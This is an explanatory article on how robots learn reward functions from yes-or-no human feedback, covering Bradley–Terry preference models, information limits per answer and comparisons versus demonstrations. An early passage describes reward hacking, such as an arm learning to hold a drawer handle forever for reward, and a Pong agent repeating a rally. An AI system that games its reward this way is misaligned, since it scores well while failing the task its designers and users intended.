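# How much robots learn from yes-or-no human feedback: reward learning and exploration

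## How a robot learns a reward from yes-or-no answers

In reward learning, a robot uses human feedback to work out what a person wants it to do. In the simplest form, the person gives only binary feedback, saying which of two attempts is better or whether an attempt succeeded. Such answers take seconds and require no skill in programming or steering a robot, but each carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, warns that a robot taught by comparisons alone may need enormous amounts of data to learn a useful reward.

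### An arm, a drawer and a reward function

Opening a drawer with a robot arm is one of 50 tasks in Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated exercises for a single Sawyer arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documents the set in detail. At every moment the arm and its surroundings are in some *state*. Meta-World describes the state in 39 numbers, which give the gripper's position and how far it is open, the position and orientation of up to two objects, the same measurements from one step earlier, and the location of the goal. The robot then takes an *action*, described by four numbers, three for how far the hand should move in each direction and one for the gripper fingers. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*.

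A *reward function* gives each state, action or trajectory a number for how good it is. A trajectory's reward is usually the sum of the rewards along it. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and adjusts its policy to increase this sum, so someone must first supply the function.

The obvious reward for the drawer task is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. But an arm that starts out moving at random will almost never open the drawer, so nearly every attempt gets 0 and the learning algorithm can't distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. Designers therefore add partial credit, such as a little for bringing the hand to the handle and more for gripping it. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) describe the painstaking cycle that follows, of writing a reward, watching how the robot behaves, and rewriting the reward. The robot may, for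 instance, learn to hold the handle forever without opening the drawer, because holding it earns a high reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores highly on the reward function as written but fails at the task the designer intended.

The details of a reward can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. Meta-World's developers wrote one set of partial-credit rewards and later replaced it with another. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms under both. One of them, PaCo, which learns many tasks at once, reached a success rate of 26.2% on a set of ten tasks with the first rewards and 73.6% on the same tasks with the second.

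Opening a drawer is an easy task to write a reward for, because "open" can be defined in centimetres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to build a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings. But most people can recognise a clean table, and binary feedback relies on that ability.

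### What a person can judge in one answer

The most studied form is the comparison of two trajectories or segments, in which a person watches two clips and picks the better one. For example, the robot's hand might reach a handle in one clip and hit the cabinet in the other. The choice can reflect anything visible, including roughness or hesitation that no designer thought to score. But the robot cannot learn from it how much better the chosen clip was, which moment decided the choice, whether either clip was any good, or why the person preferred one. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt might use the gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Reasonable people will disagree about which is better overall,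 and the robot cannot tell from the choice alone whether it was based on hygiene or on dropping the toast.

A person can also compare two single states by how close each is to a goal. In the 2023 work, Torne and colleagues showed people pairs of states the robot had already reached and asked which was nearer to the target. If the task is to open a drawer, a slightly open drawer is nearer than a closed one with the hand beside it. The answer reflects only progress, not how the arm got there, whether it scratched the furniture, or what it should do next. The comparison requires a task with an end state, so it suits opening drawers better than walking gracefully. People also misjudge progress, particularly when they do not know the best way to do the task.

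To give a success label, a person looks at one attempt and marks whether it achieved the task. This is an absolute verdict, unlike a comparison, which can favor one of two failed attempts. The label doesn't record partial progress or identify the step that went wrong, so an arm that pulled the drawer almost to the mark gets the same label as one that never moved.

The remaining form is approval or disapproval given live, while the robot acts. The best-known system is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) represents its feedback as −1, 0 or +1 for an action in a state, so there are strictly three values rather than two. The person judges particular actions, which makes the feedback much more local than a success label, but it is still unclear what they were reacting to,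 because the arm has moved on by the time they respond. When the robot acts quickly, TAMER spreads each signal over the recent states and actions according to a probability distribution, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) explains.

Designers also disagree about what approval means. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER's designers took it as roughly the long-run value of the action under the policy the trainer has in mind. The designers of a rival system, COACH, took it as the action's advantage, or how much better it is than what the robot currently tends to do. Under COACH's interpretation, a trainer should praise the robot's first successful grip on the handle but not its hundredth. Trainers do behave somewhat like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent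 Human Feedback* (2019) notes that they praise good behaviour less and less once the robot has settled into it. Silence may therefore mean that the robot is doing well or that the trainer has looked away.

### From choices to a reward model

To learn from comparisons a robot needs some assumption about how a person's choices relate to their reward function. People are not perfectly consistent, so the assumption has to be about probabilities. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the rewards of two trajectories, the chance that the person prefers *A* is

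$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option, from a coin flip at β = 0 to every time as β grows without limit. Suppose β = 1 and a clip of the arm gripping the handle is worth 1 more than a clip of it hovering nearby. The model then gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the grip. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%. With a difference of 1, the chance is over 99% at β = 5 and 52% at β = 0.1.

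The robot does not know *R*. It keeps a *reward model*, its own estimate of the reward function, usually in the form of a neural network, and adjusts the network until the choices it predicts agree with the choices people made. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

where *y* is 1 if the person chose *A* and 0 if they chose *B*. In the example, a person who picks the grip adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. A person who picks the hovering clip adds 1.31, and pushes the network harder towards revising its rewards. Where the interface allows a tie, *y* is one half; pairs that the person cannot compare drop out of the data. The same formula serves for comparing states, with a score for closeness to the goal in place of *R*.

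The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. The robot also can't separate β from the scale of the rewards using the answers alone, because doubling β and halving every reward gives identical predictions. Many methods leave β at 1 and let the network learn the scale.

Another problem is that under Bradley–Terry, mistakes die out as the difference between the clips grows, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two learning methods on simulated teachers with various human failings. Both methods did fairly well when a teacher skipped poor pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when it gave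 wrong answers, either by flipping one answer in ten or by choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities at β = 1.

### The loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy on a reward model learned from comparisons. For the drawer it runs like this:

1. The arm acts under its current policy, which at the start is more or less random, and stores its trajectories.
2. A program cuts the trajectories into segments and picks pairs of them, either at random or by some estimate of which pairs would be most informative.
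3. A person watches each pair and chooses.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's numbers as if they were the true reward.
6. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and new pairs come from those.

The reward model scores every step the robot takes, including the great majority that no person watches, which reduces the amount of human feedback needed. To score new behavior well, the model needs new comparisons as the robot improves, because a model fitted only to early, clumsy attempts has no data on what a better policy does. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the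 same rally endlessly.

That 2017 paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, is the starting point for most later work, though it was not the first of its kind. Riad Akrour and colleagues had published the same basic approach by 2012, for much smaller problems and with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues extended it to neural networks and to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and showed them pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average.

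On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. On one of them, Qbert, the program trained on human answers never got past the first level. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no pre-existing reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. These results call for some caution because each result with real people rests on a single training run, and the researchers themselves gave the answers for the backflip and for two of the eight robot tasks. They also found that the robot learned far more per answer from clips than from single frames.

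### Human answers and robot experience

The method needs both human answers and robot experience. *Label efficiency* is how few answers it needs to reach a given performance, and *sample efficiency* is how little experience it needs, measured in steps, episodes or hours. The two can change independently. For example, a robot that practises for longer between questions may need fewer answers but more experience.

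Which cost matters more, robot experience or human attention, depends on whether the robot is simulated or physical. Christiano and colleagues worked in simulators, where experience is much cheaper than human attention. For an Atari game, they estimated about $25 for computing and about $36 for labels at the US minimum wage. Opening a drawer in Meta-World has needed more answers than Christiano's robot tasks. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) report that PEBBLE, an established method, reached 94% success with 5,000 answers from a simulated teacher and 98% with 10,000. The spread between runs was 8 percentage points, so the second 5,000 answers produced little measurable improvement. At the contractors' pace, a person would take four to seven hours to give the first 5,000.

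A physical arm, unlike a simulated one, has to open drawers in real time, and a person has to close them again. In their 2026 experiments on real robots, Torne and colleagues used 239 to 325 compared pairs per task and 128 to 400 robot attempts. People judged each pair on several criteria. The team ruled out PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in simulation, because it needs too much experience for a real robot.

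In step 2 of the loop, the program can only build questions from what the robot has done, so the robot's exploration limits what a person can teach it. Lee and colleagues point out that a robot with a random policy covers few states and does nothing coherent, so its clips all look alike and a teacher can convey very little by choosing between them. If every clip shows the arm waving above the table, the person can say which waving they prefer, but not that pulling the handle is good. PEBBLE addresses part of this problem by having the robot seek out varied states before the program asks any questions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) lists better exploration among the main ways researchers try to reduce the number of labels.

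## How much information one yes-or-no answer carries

The number of answers a robot needs depends on how much it can learn from each one. Information theory measures this in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and usually much less, because people make mistakes and the robot can often predict the answer.

### Entropy and the one-bit ceiling

When an event with probability *p* happens, it brings log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A fair coin landing heads brings 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance brings 3. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity *X* is its average surprise:

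$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy is zero when the value is certain and highest, at log₂ *N* bits, when all *N* possible values are equally likely. So a quantity with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit. If one of the two has a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 98% it is 0.14 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Let *R* be the person's reward function and *Y* the answer to a query. The information gain from the query is the mutual information between the two:

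$$I(R;Y) = H(R) - H(R \mid Y)$$

Here *H*(*R* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the reward that remains after the answer, averaged over the answers the person might give. This is awkward to compute when there are very many possible reward functions, but there is an easier route. The total uncertainty about *R* and *Y* together is the same whichever of them the robot learns first:

$$H(R) + H(Y \mid R) = H(Y) + H(R \mid Y)$$

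Rearranging gives

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function exactly, so it measures the person's inconsistency. The first term is at most 1 bit and the second is never negative, so the robot gains at most 1 bit per answer. This limit applies no matter how long the clips are or how carefully the person watches them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) cites it as the reason that learning from comparisons typically takes so much data.

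An example in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows why both terms matter. A household robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for plates, and it starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The robot's model gives the two answers equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit, and an infallible answer would halve the range of speeds. But a real person can't tell the two speeds apart and picks at random. The second term is then also 1 bit, so the robot learns nothing.

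### What mistakes cost

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a person wants a drawer opened quickly or gently. It shows them a fast, jerky pull and a slow, smooth one, and they choose between them. A perfectly reliable choice would give the robot 1 bit of information. If the person's choice matches their reward function 90% of the time, their inconsistency removes 0.47 bits and the robot gains 0.53. If it matches 60% of the time, the robot gains only 0.03 bits, about one-eighteenth as much.

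Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, if one option's reward is 1 higher than the other's but the robot doesn't know which, the person is right 73% of the time and the robot gains 0.16 bits from the answer. If β falls to 0.5, the gain falls to 0.04 bits, about a quarter as much. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the general result that information grows with the square of β when β is small.

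Xing interprets β as attention and lets it vary from one query to the next. People may split evenly between two clips because the clips are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to see, such as a gripper slowly cracking the handle. Standard reward models treat both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to distinguish reward from attention, or from habits such as favouring the clip on the left, even if we collect more of the same choices.

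A robot can also end up worse off by trusting answers too much. In the drawer example, suppose the person is right 60% of the time but the robot assumes 90%. After each first answer, it puts a 90% probability on the hypothesis that the answer supports. Its average surprise on learning the truth would be

$$0.6\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.4\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.42 \text{ bits}$$

If the robot had ignored the answer, the surprise would have been 1 bit. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) observed the same effect in *Human irrationality*, where a robot learning from simulated people's demonstrations could do worse with the wrong model of their biases than if it inferred nothing from their behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also found that overestimating people's rationality could badly damage the learned reward, and recommended estimating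 β from real data for each type of feedback.

### Labels for rare successes

Even a success label that is never wrong carries little information if the robot almost always fails. If the robot succeeds 2% of the time, it can predict failure with 98% confidence, so the label carries at most 0.14 bits on average. About four-fifths of that comes from successes, which carry 5.6 bits each but occur on average only once in 50 attempts, while each failure carries 0.03 bits. There is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will include no success, which leaves the robot little to learn from. Labels are most informative when the robot succeeds half the time, and at a 98% success rate they again carry at most 0.14 bits on average. Comparisons can avoid this problem because two failed attempts may still differ in ways the person cares about.

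A success label also discards information about how well an attempt went. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this loss on a task outside robotics, drawing boxes around objects in photographs. One model received a graded reward for how closely its box overlapped the correct one. Two others received only a pass or fail, one with a pass mark of 50% overlap and the other with 75%. All three scored about 78% when 50% overlap counted as correct, but each pass-or-fail model fell behind the graded model at standards stricter than its own pass mark. Giving the pass-or-fail models more attempts per image did not close the gap. The graded model used a different training algorithm, which may explain some of the difference.

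Designers can add information without asking the person for more feedback. The robot system in *π*0.6* (2025) gets one success label per attempt, but its reward function also subtracts 1 for every step before the end. The robot can therefore learn from the number of steps that a quick success is better than a slow one.

### Counting reward functions

The one-bit ceiling sets a minimum number of answers. After *n* yes-or-no answers there are at most 2ⁿ possible records of what the person said. The robot can't distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same record, so to tell *N* reward functions apart it needs 2ⁿ to be at least *N*:

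$$n \ge \log_2 N$$

A reward function might have ten weights, for features such as speed, roughness and distance from the handle. Learning each weight to one part in a hundred means identifying one of 100¹⁰ combinations. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 66.4, so the robot needs a minimum of about 66 error-free answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, each carries at most 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to about 125.

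| How often the answer is right | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for ten weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | about 66 |
| 99% | 0.92 | about 72 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 125 |
| 75% | 0.19 | about 350 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 2,290 |

A robot can reach 66 only if every query splits the remaining possibilities in half. Each split needs a suitable pair of clips, and a robot that has only waved its arm above a table will not have one. The bound also assumes that the person's true reward function is on the list and that all the candidates are equally likely at the start. The higher figures further assume that the person's mistakes are independent. If a person misjudges a clip because they cannot see the handle cracking, asking again will not correct the error.

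The robot may not need to be right every time. A standard result called Fano's inequality covers this case. If the answers carry *I* bits in total about *N* equally likely reward functions, the chance of choosing the wrong one is at least

$$1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

With 50 answers at 90% reliability, the robot in the example gets at most 26.6 bits of information, so it will choose wrongly at least 58% of the time. Xing uses a version of this inequality to show that the limit depends on the total information in the answers, so a few careful comparisons can give the robot more information than many careless ones.

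Christiano and colleagues trained neural reward models for simulated robots on 700 comparisons, which carry at most 700 bits. Fixing each weight of a network with 100,000 weights to one part in a hundred would take about 664,000 bits, but the answers do not have to determine every weight. Many settings of the weights give the same rewards, and many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. The design of the network and its training also make some reward functions far more likely than others before any answers arrive.

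The bound therefore applies to what the robot has to learn about the person, whatever the size of the network. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that the mutual information between the true reward function and the learned one can't exceed the number of bits the designer supplied. Anything else in a reward model trained on 700 comparisons comes from the designer's other choices or from chance.

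In practice, neural reward models seem to use answers inefficiently. Bıyık and colleagues (2023) write that these models typically need tens of thousands of comparisons, although Christiano's robots needed far fewer. PEBBLE needed 5,000 answers to reach a 94% success rate at opening the simulated drawer. Expressing the goal of an open drawer very likely takes far fewer than 5,000 bits. Most of those answers probably carried much less than one bit, or the learning algorithm failed to use the information they carried.

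### How comparisons cut down the feasible set

The effect of each answer is easiest to picture when the reward is a weighted sum of features. If Φ(*A*) lists the features of trajectory *A* and *w* lists the weights, the reward is *w* · Φ(*A*). When a person who makes no mistakes prefers *A* to *B*, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) \ge 0$$

The weights that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a half-space. The feasible set is the overlap of all the half-spaces, so each new answer either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the volume of the feasible set to measure the remaining ambiguity.

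Suppose a person gives speed a weight of 1 and roughness a weight of −*c*, where *c* is unknown. They choose a clip that is 2 units faster and 1 unit rougher than the alternative, so *c* is at most 2. They then reject a clip that is 1 unit faster and 1 unit rougher, so *c* is at least 1. Together, these answers show that the person would give up between 1 and 2 units of speed to avoid one unit of roughness. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking whether *c* is above 1.5 yields one bit, but asking whether it is above 3 yields nothing because the answer is already certain.

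Robots often learn little from random queries. Larian and colleagues taught simulated robots to cross a grid containing lava, where touching lava had by far the largest weight in the reward. Two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so many comparisons were uninformative.

If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot cannot rule out any weights. When the person is right 90% of the time, the robot multiplies the probability of the weights on the side of the boundary that matches the answer by 0.9 and the probability of the others by 0.1, then rescales so the total is 1. Over many answers, the probability concentrates in the feasible set that error-free answers would have left.

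### What comparisons leave open

Some ambiguity about the reward function would remain even if the robot could ask every question infinitely many times. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, at least closely enough to find the best behaviour.

Error-free comparisons can never determine the overall scale of the reward, because doubling all the weights leaves every half-space unchanged. This is usually harmless, since the best policy stays the same. But when a designer adds another reward, such as an exploration bonus, the scale affects which of the two dominates.

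Adding a constant to the reward at every step can do more damage. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the drawer opens. An attempt that opens it in 10 steps scores −10, and one that waves the arm for 50 steps scores −50. If the reward model adds 2 to every step, the scores become +10 and +50, and the robot learns to avoid opening the drawer. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal the error, because both clips gain the same amount. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that standard reward learning performed catastrophically in grid worlds for this reason unless they corrected for it. Christiano and colleagues took a common precaution, which is to make every attempt last the same number of steps.

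In theory, comparing clips of different lengths also removes the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length determine the reward of every possible step, if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the robot knows β. But the result relies on questions that it is hard to see how a person would answer, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip.

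If people compare only complete attempts, another ambiguity remains, which researchers call potential shaping. A reward model might add 5 points when the hand reaches the handle and subtract them when the hand leaves or the attempt ends. These points cancel out over a complete attempt, so they don't affect any comparison or change which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that noisy comparisons of this kind are enough to determine the best policy, provided that people can see everything that happens.

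Comparisons also give no information about features that never differ between attempts. If the training kitchen has no glasses near the drawer, the robot cannot learn from the answers how much the person minds a broken glass. Larian and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even after unlimited feedback in one environment, and that feedback from a second environment can remove some of it.

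### What noisy choices reveal

An error-free choice shows which option is better but doesn't directly show how much better. That amount matters when the robot has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose a sharp tug on a stuck drawer has a 50% chance of opening it and a 50% chance of breaking the handle. Leaving the drawer shut is worth 0 and breaking the handle is worth −10. If opening the drawer is worth 11, tugging is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should do it. If opening it is worth 9, tugging is worth −0.5 on average and the robot should leave the drawer alone. Knox and colleagues, who supplied these numbers, point out that error-free comparisons of the outcomes are identical in both cases, because the person always prefers an open drawer to a shut one and a shut drawer to a broken handle.

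A person's mistakes give the robot information about how much better one option is than the other, because under Bradley–Terry people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. With β = 0.1, they would choose the open drawer over the shut one 75% of the time if opening it is worth 11, and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. But mistakes also make it harder for the robot to tell which option is better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisy person's exact choice probabilities would identify it completely.

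But estimating those probabilities takes many answers. To tell 75% from 71% with a 5% chance of error either way, the robot would need about 1,400 answers to the same query. With β = 1, the person would choose the shut drawer only about once in 60,000 answers or once in 8,000, so the robot would almost never see the mistakes it needs to estimate the probabilities.

Engineers use the same effect to measure signals with sensors that record only a plus or a minus. Such readings alone contain no information about the signal's size, but *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) shows that adding random noise, called dither, before each reading makes it possible to recover the size. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) notes that the engineer knows exactly how much noise went into each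 reading. A robot, however, has to guess how a person's mistakes arise.

Wrongly guessing how people make mistakes can be a serious problem. If a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair, however large the difference between the options, their mistakes carry no information about how strongly they prefer one option. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in people's answers.

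Xing gives an example in which uneven attention reverses a ranking. Three options *A*, *B* and *C* have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose *A* over *B* 60% of the time, *A* over *C* 60% of the time and *B* over *C* 88% of the time, perhaps because *C*'s faults are obvious only next to *B*. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks *B* first because, under that model, 88% implies a very large reward difference. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 human votes on chatbot answers and found more than chance would explain. Fitting the votes to a single reward scale lost only about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for chance. Pooling votes from different people and questions could also have caused the inconsistencies.

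Error-free choices can reveal the relative strength of preferences if the robot can offer enough different trade-offs. In the example of speed and roughness, each answer narrowed the range of possible exchange rates between the two, and further answers could narrow it to any desired precision. The stuck drawer has only three outcomes, so there are no intermediate trade-offs to test. The robot could instead ask about the gamble, for example whether the person would rather leave the drawer shut or accept a 50% chance of breaking the handle. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between gambles determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping, except in situations the robot can't reach.

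People may already take risk into account when they judge some clips. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the robot's decisions, not just the rewards it collected during the clip. They compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second clip. If people choose this way, even error-free comparisons are enough to identify the best policy, and added constants and risky actions don't interfere. In a grid-world delivery task, this model predicted people's choices better than the standard one. It assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is less likely on tasks they don't know well.

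## Binary comparisons against demonstrations, corrections and other feedback

A binary comparison gives the robot at most one bit of information. A person can also teach a robot by steering its arm through the task, pushing it off a bad path or hitting the stop button, and some of these actions can provide far more. Whether they teach better than comparisons depends largely on how much feedback the robot will get and how well the person can give it.

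### Feedback as a choice

To weigh such different kinds of feedback against each other, a robot needs one way of interpreting them all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some robot behaviour, and the person tends to pick options whose behaviour has a high reward. If *C* is the set of options and ψ(*c*) is the trajectory that option *c* stands for, the chance that the person picks *c* is

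$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options and each is a single trajectory.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
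| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Freezing on the spot, or finishing the planned motion |
| Approval | Approving or disapproving | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected |

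When someone presses the stop button as a robot's arm swings towards a glass, the robot can treat the press as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping the arm to letting it finish the swing. Disapproval means that the robot did worse than the person expected, which fits the way trainers praise good behaviour less once a robot behaves that way consistently. But the robot isn't given the trajectory the person expected, so that trajectory has to be inferred.

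People also reveal their preferences without meaning to. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a pristine carpet, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. Jeon and colleagues add that the type of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who hits the stop button when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

In a comparison the options are on the screen, but in a demonstration the robot has to infer what else the person could have done, and a mistake there can make it learn the wrong preference. Suppose the joystick can't turn the gripper sideways, so the person opens the drawer with an awkward grip. If the robot's model wrongly includes turning the gripper as an option, the robot will infer that the person likes the awkward grip.

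### What a demonstration can carry

If a demonstration lasts 50 steps and the person chooses one of four actions at each step, there are 4⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the demonstration could carry up to 100 bits. Much of that may have nothing to do with the reward. The information gain is still *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*), where *Y* is now the whole demonstration. If the person's hand drifts for reasons unrelated to the reward, the drift adds equally to both terms and cancels out.

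Even a flawless demonstration can only distinguish between reward functions that have different best trajectories. If the reward functions the robot is considering have 16 different best trajectories between them, the demonstration carries at most 4 bits of information about the reward, as much as four ideal comparisons. If there is only one sensible way to open a drawer, a demonstration carries no information about the reward, although the robot can still copy it.

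One demonstration can reveal a great deal about the reward when the options vary finely. Suppose the reward is speed minus *c* times roughness, and roughness is the square of speed. The best speed is then 1/(2*c*). If a person who makes no mistakes demonstrates a speed of 0.25, the robot can infer that *c* is exactly 2. With comparisons, it could only approach 2 by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

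A demonstration constrains the feasible set with one half-space for each alternative the person passed over. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal and may cross a rug on the way. One comparison, between a path over the rug and a path around it, ruled out the reward functions that favour the rug. It gave no information about the goal, because both paths ended there. One demonstration ruled out reward functions that favour crossing the rug, dirtying it or missing the goal. A correction did almost as well as the demonstration but, like the comparison, gave no information about the goal.

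### Few answers and many

Larian and colleagues measured the advantage of demonstrations in a small grid world with white and grey cells, where the robot had to learn a reward weight for each colour. They drew queries at random and calculated how much of the space of possible weights remained feasible. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of the space.

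The ranking changes when feedback is unlimited. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons then leave a smaller feasible set than corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops.

The proof uses the fact that a demonstration establishes that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting state. A comparison could establish each of those facts separately, so unlimited comparisons rule out everything that unlimited demonstrations rule out. Comparisons also rank the inferior trajectories. Demonstrations may show that opening the drawer gently is best, but they don't show whether yanking it open is better than leaving it shut.

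Similar reasoning applies to corrections, which only compare trajectories from the same starting state, and to emergency stops, which only compare stopping with continuing. A stop gives no information about a feature that the robot's trajectory does not involve.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake. The teacher must also be able to compare any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places. Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one comparison provides information about the reward that the other kind of feedback does not. Without this last assumption, the proof shows only that comparisons are at least as good as the other feedback.

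The difference may also matter less in practice than the size of the feasible set suggests, because every reward function consistent with unlimited demonstrations makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, or at least tied for best. A robot that stays in the same kitchen doesn't need to know whether yanking the drawer is better than leaving it shut, but it would if it moved to a kitchen where the drawer sticks and a gentle pull fails. Knowing how inferior trajectories rank could also help during training, when most of what the robot does is far from optimal.

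It is also unclear how many queries comparisons need to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20 queries, and demonstrations stayed ahead at every budget, although comparisons came close at 15 to 20.

In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, comparisons overtook demonstrations within ten queries. The robot moved through grids of coloured cells and had to learn how much red, green and blue were worth. Demonstrations shrank the feasible set sharply at first and then added little, while comparisons shrank it more slowly but eventually further. A robot that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer queries than one limited to comparisons. A program chose each query to shrink the feasible set as much as possible, which probably explains why comparisons caught up sooner than in the random draws of Larian and colleagues.

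In the lava grids, even random emergency stops taught the robot more than random comparisons, which were often uninformative, because the stops tended to come just before the robot touched lava. Larian and colleagues also tested a program that knew the true reward and chose both the grids and the queries. To cover everything that feedback could teach there, the program needed an average of 5.5 different grids with demonstrations, 7.5 with comparisons and 12 with emergency stops.

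Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, built the order of demonstrations first and comparisons second into a method called DemPref. The person starts by giving a few demonstrations *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and the robot uses them to form a rough belief about the weights *w*:

$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\, \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_i \Phi(D_i)\Big)$$

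Here *P*(*w*) is the robot's belief before any demonstrations, and β_D is the rationality parameter for demonstrations. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable. The formula is simpler than the general model of choice because it leaves out the sum over everything else the person could have shown.

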